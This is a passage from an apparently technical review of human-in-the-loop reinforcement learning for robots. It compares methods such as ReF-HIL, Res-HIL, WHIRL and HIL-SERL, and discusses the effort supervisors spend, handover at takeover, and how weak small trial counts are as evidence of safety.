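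ReF-HIL, Luo and colleagues' method for lowering the values of steps before a takeover, adds two sources of guidance. One is a separate critic trained mainly on successful human behaviour. It sets a floor under the value of a reference action, so that the main critic does not underrate what worked. The other is a mark that the operator can put on states from which success is no longer possible. With $h$ steps to go, the critic learns that such a state is worth

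$$F_h = -c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{h-1})$$

where $c$ is the cost of one step. This value represents wasted time and no success. For a car about to crash, the designers would have to add the harm.

ReF-HIL also restricts exploration, using a network that learns which actions people tend to take in each state. Training lets the policy seek higher value among actions that score at least 90% as high as the reference action, and pulls it back from all others. The robots reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and 91.7% to 100% in the final tests. In an emergency, though, the restriction would help only if people had demonstrated the right response, and it could hinder an agent that had to discover one.

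### Correcting a policy that stays fixed

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, leave the policy learned from demonstrations unchanged and train a second one to correct it:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}}$$

The correction $a_{\text{res}}$ starts at zero, so the robot initially follows the base policy it learned by copying. During a takeover, the target for the correction is the person's action minus the base policy's action. If the base policy would move the robot 2 millimetres left and the person moves it 5 millimetres right, the target is 7 millimetres right. The three steps before a takeover also receive penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, with the largest on the last step.

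On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in eight minutes. Without direct training on the human corrections, it reached only 20% in 30 minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% but still needed frequent help. The robot can still forget a response that its fixed base policy retains, because the learned correction can cancel it.

WHIRL, from *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also corrects a fixed policy. It trains a network to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step and penalises the policy for actions that make one likely. Unlike RLIF, it keeps this penalty out of the critic, so an operator's habits do not affect the estimated return. The drawback is that TD learning does not carry the penalty back to earlier decisions, so the penalty has a short horizon.

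A robot hand with 16 joints picked up a cube in all 30 trials, compared with 25 when trained with a similar method without the predictions, and opened a drawer in 19 of 20, compared with 15. In the drawer task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. Each result comes from one training run, with one operator who knew which method was running.

### Why HIL-SERL does worse in later papers

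HIL-SERL solved all the tasks in its original study but did much worse in several comparisons by developers of newer methods. The table gives the average success rate over five tasks in each study.

| Comparison | HIL-SERL | New method |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | 81% | 88% |
| UniIntervene++ | 84% | 90% |
| PACT | 58% | 83% |
| Res-HIL | 56% | 97% |
| ReF-HIL | 5% | 96% |

Training time explains part of the gap. In the original experiments, robots trained for one to six hours, while Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for the easiest task and 45 for the others. On a harder peg insertion, HIL-SERL reached 30% after ten minutes and 94% by the end. But time doesn't explain the whole gap, because in PACT's hardest task HIL-SERL reached 10% after training for 143 minutes, longer than PACT's 122.

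Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In one Res-HIL task, the robot had to insert a lid one edge at a time, because pushing it straight through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL scored 84% under this rule but would have scored 100% if unsafe insertions had counted as successes.

The tasks and robots also differ. HIL-SERL never completed Res-HIL's cable task, in which the robot must guide a cable around a post before plugging it in. Even on similar tasks, results depend on cameras, controllers and the operator's technique, which the original team had tuned for its own robots. For instance, HIL-SERL inserted memory cards in 100% of the original trials but only 85% in the UniIntervene study. The ReF-HIL study adapted the public HIL-SERL code to its robot and gave all methods the same demonstrations, but HIL-SERL's 5% success rate suggests the code may not have suited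 the new setting. The comparisons show that HIL-SERL is hard to transfer, and they probably overstate how much better the newer methods are.

### What supervision costs the supervisor

Human effort is usually measured as the share of steps under human control, which leaves out the time people spend watching. HIL-SERL's twelve separately trained skills took almost 24 hours of training in total, and for most of them an operator had to be ready to step in throughout. With UniIntervene++, a two-hour run at the average rate would need less than one minute of human steering. The remaining takeovers occur mainly when the untrained policy might enter an unsafe state. But the human override is still the last safeguard, so someone has to stay alert for the full two hours.

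This may make fatigue worse, because it is hard to concentrate when almost nothing happens. Yin and colleagues present WHIRL as a way to reduce fatigue, but their experiments measure steps under human control, not fatigue or missed dangers.

Reaction delay affects both safety and learning. Suppose an operator needs 0.7 seconds to notice a mistake and take over. Res-HIL's robot acts seven times a second, so it takes about five steps in that time. The direct penalties cover only the last three, so the original mistake is penalised only indirectly, through TD learning. ReF-HIL runs at ten steps a second and corrects up to ten steps, so it would cover the mistake. But if the operator takes over too late to prevent harm, relabelling the steps only helps the next attempt.

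Human corrections are often imperfect, and copying them too closely can lower a robot's success rate. In ReF-HIL's cable task, success after about 70 minutes was 45% with a constant penalty for departing from the reference action and 90% without it, although each figure comes from a single run. SiLRI, one of the methods in that comparison, adjusts how closely the policy must imitate people according to how uncertain their corrections are. ROVE, another 2026 system, also treats takeovers as mixed in quality. Operators also differ in caution, and Yin and colleagues warn that WHIRL may need recalibrating for a new operator.

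The handover itself can cause trouble. WHIRL's operator controls the robot hand with a glove. If a robot finger is bent by 40 degrees when the operator takes over, and the operator's own finger by only 10, the robot's finger would suddenly open by 30 degrees and might drop the object. WHIRL therefore adds only the operator's movement since the takeover to the robot's position at that moment:

$$q_t = q_{t_0}^{\text{robot}} + \big(R(g_t) - R(g_{t_0})\big)$$

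Here $t_0$ is the moment of takeover, and $R$ converts the glove reading $g$ into joint angles. A robot finger that is at 40 degrees at takeover stays there, and moves to 45 if the operator's finger bends by 5.

If an agent can ask for help, people may not need to watch it constantly. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied simulated tasks with irreversible states, such as an object that has fallen off the table. Their agent learns to recognise and avoid these states, and asks for a person's help if it ends up in one anyway. It needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. Labelling also takes little work. Every state after the first irreversible one is irreversible too, so a person can find the turning point by repeatedly halving the run, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 steps. This approach saves a lot of human effort when failure only means picking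 up an object. A car would have to ask long enough before the irreversible state for a person to respond.

### Are these robots learning rare critical behaviours?

As in the earlier experiments with demonstrations and takeovers, most of these robots practise the critical movement in every attempt, so their success is weak evidence of how well they would learn a response they rarely need. The trials are also few by safety standards. By the $3/n$ rule, HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. WHIRL's 30 successes with the cube are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, and PVP4Real's 20 emergency stops with one of about 14%. These limits apply only to the conditions tested. WHIRL's trials, for instance, varied the position of objects only within the area used for the demonstrations.

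PVP4Real is the clearest case of a staged hazard with a measured result. HIL-SERL also deliberately disturbed its robots by forcing a gripper open or moving the circuit board during an insertion. The robots often recovered by grasping the object again or following the slot, but the paper presents these tests as examples and reports no success rates for them.

Short training is an advantage only if the hazard appears during it. If a person stepped in front of the delivery robot once an hour on average, a seven-minute session would have only about a 10% chance of including one such event. Two hours of training would include about two, which gives the robot very few examples of an emergency stop. PVP4Real avoided this problem by staging the encounters. Its tests directly followed training, so they don't show whether the robot would still stop after weeks of learning in empty corridors.
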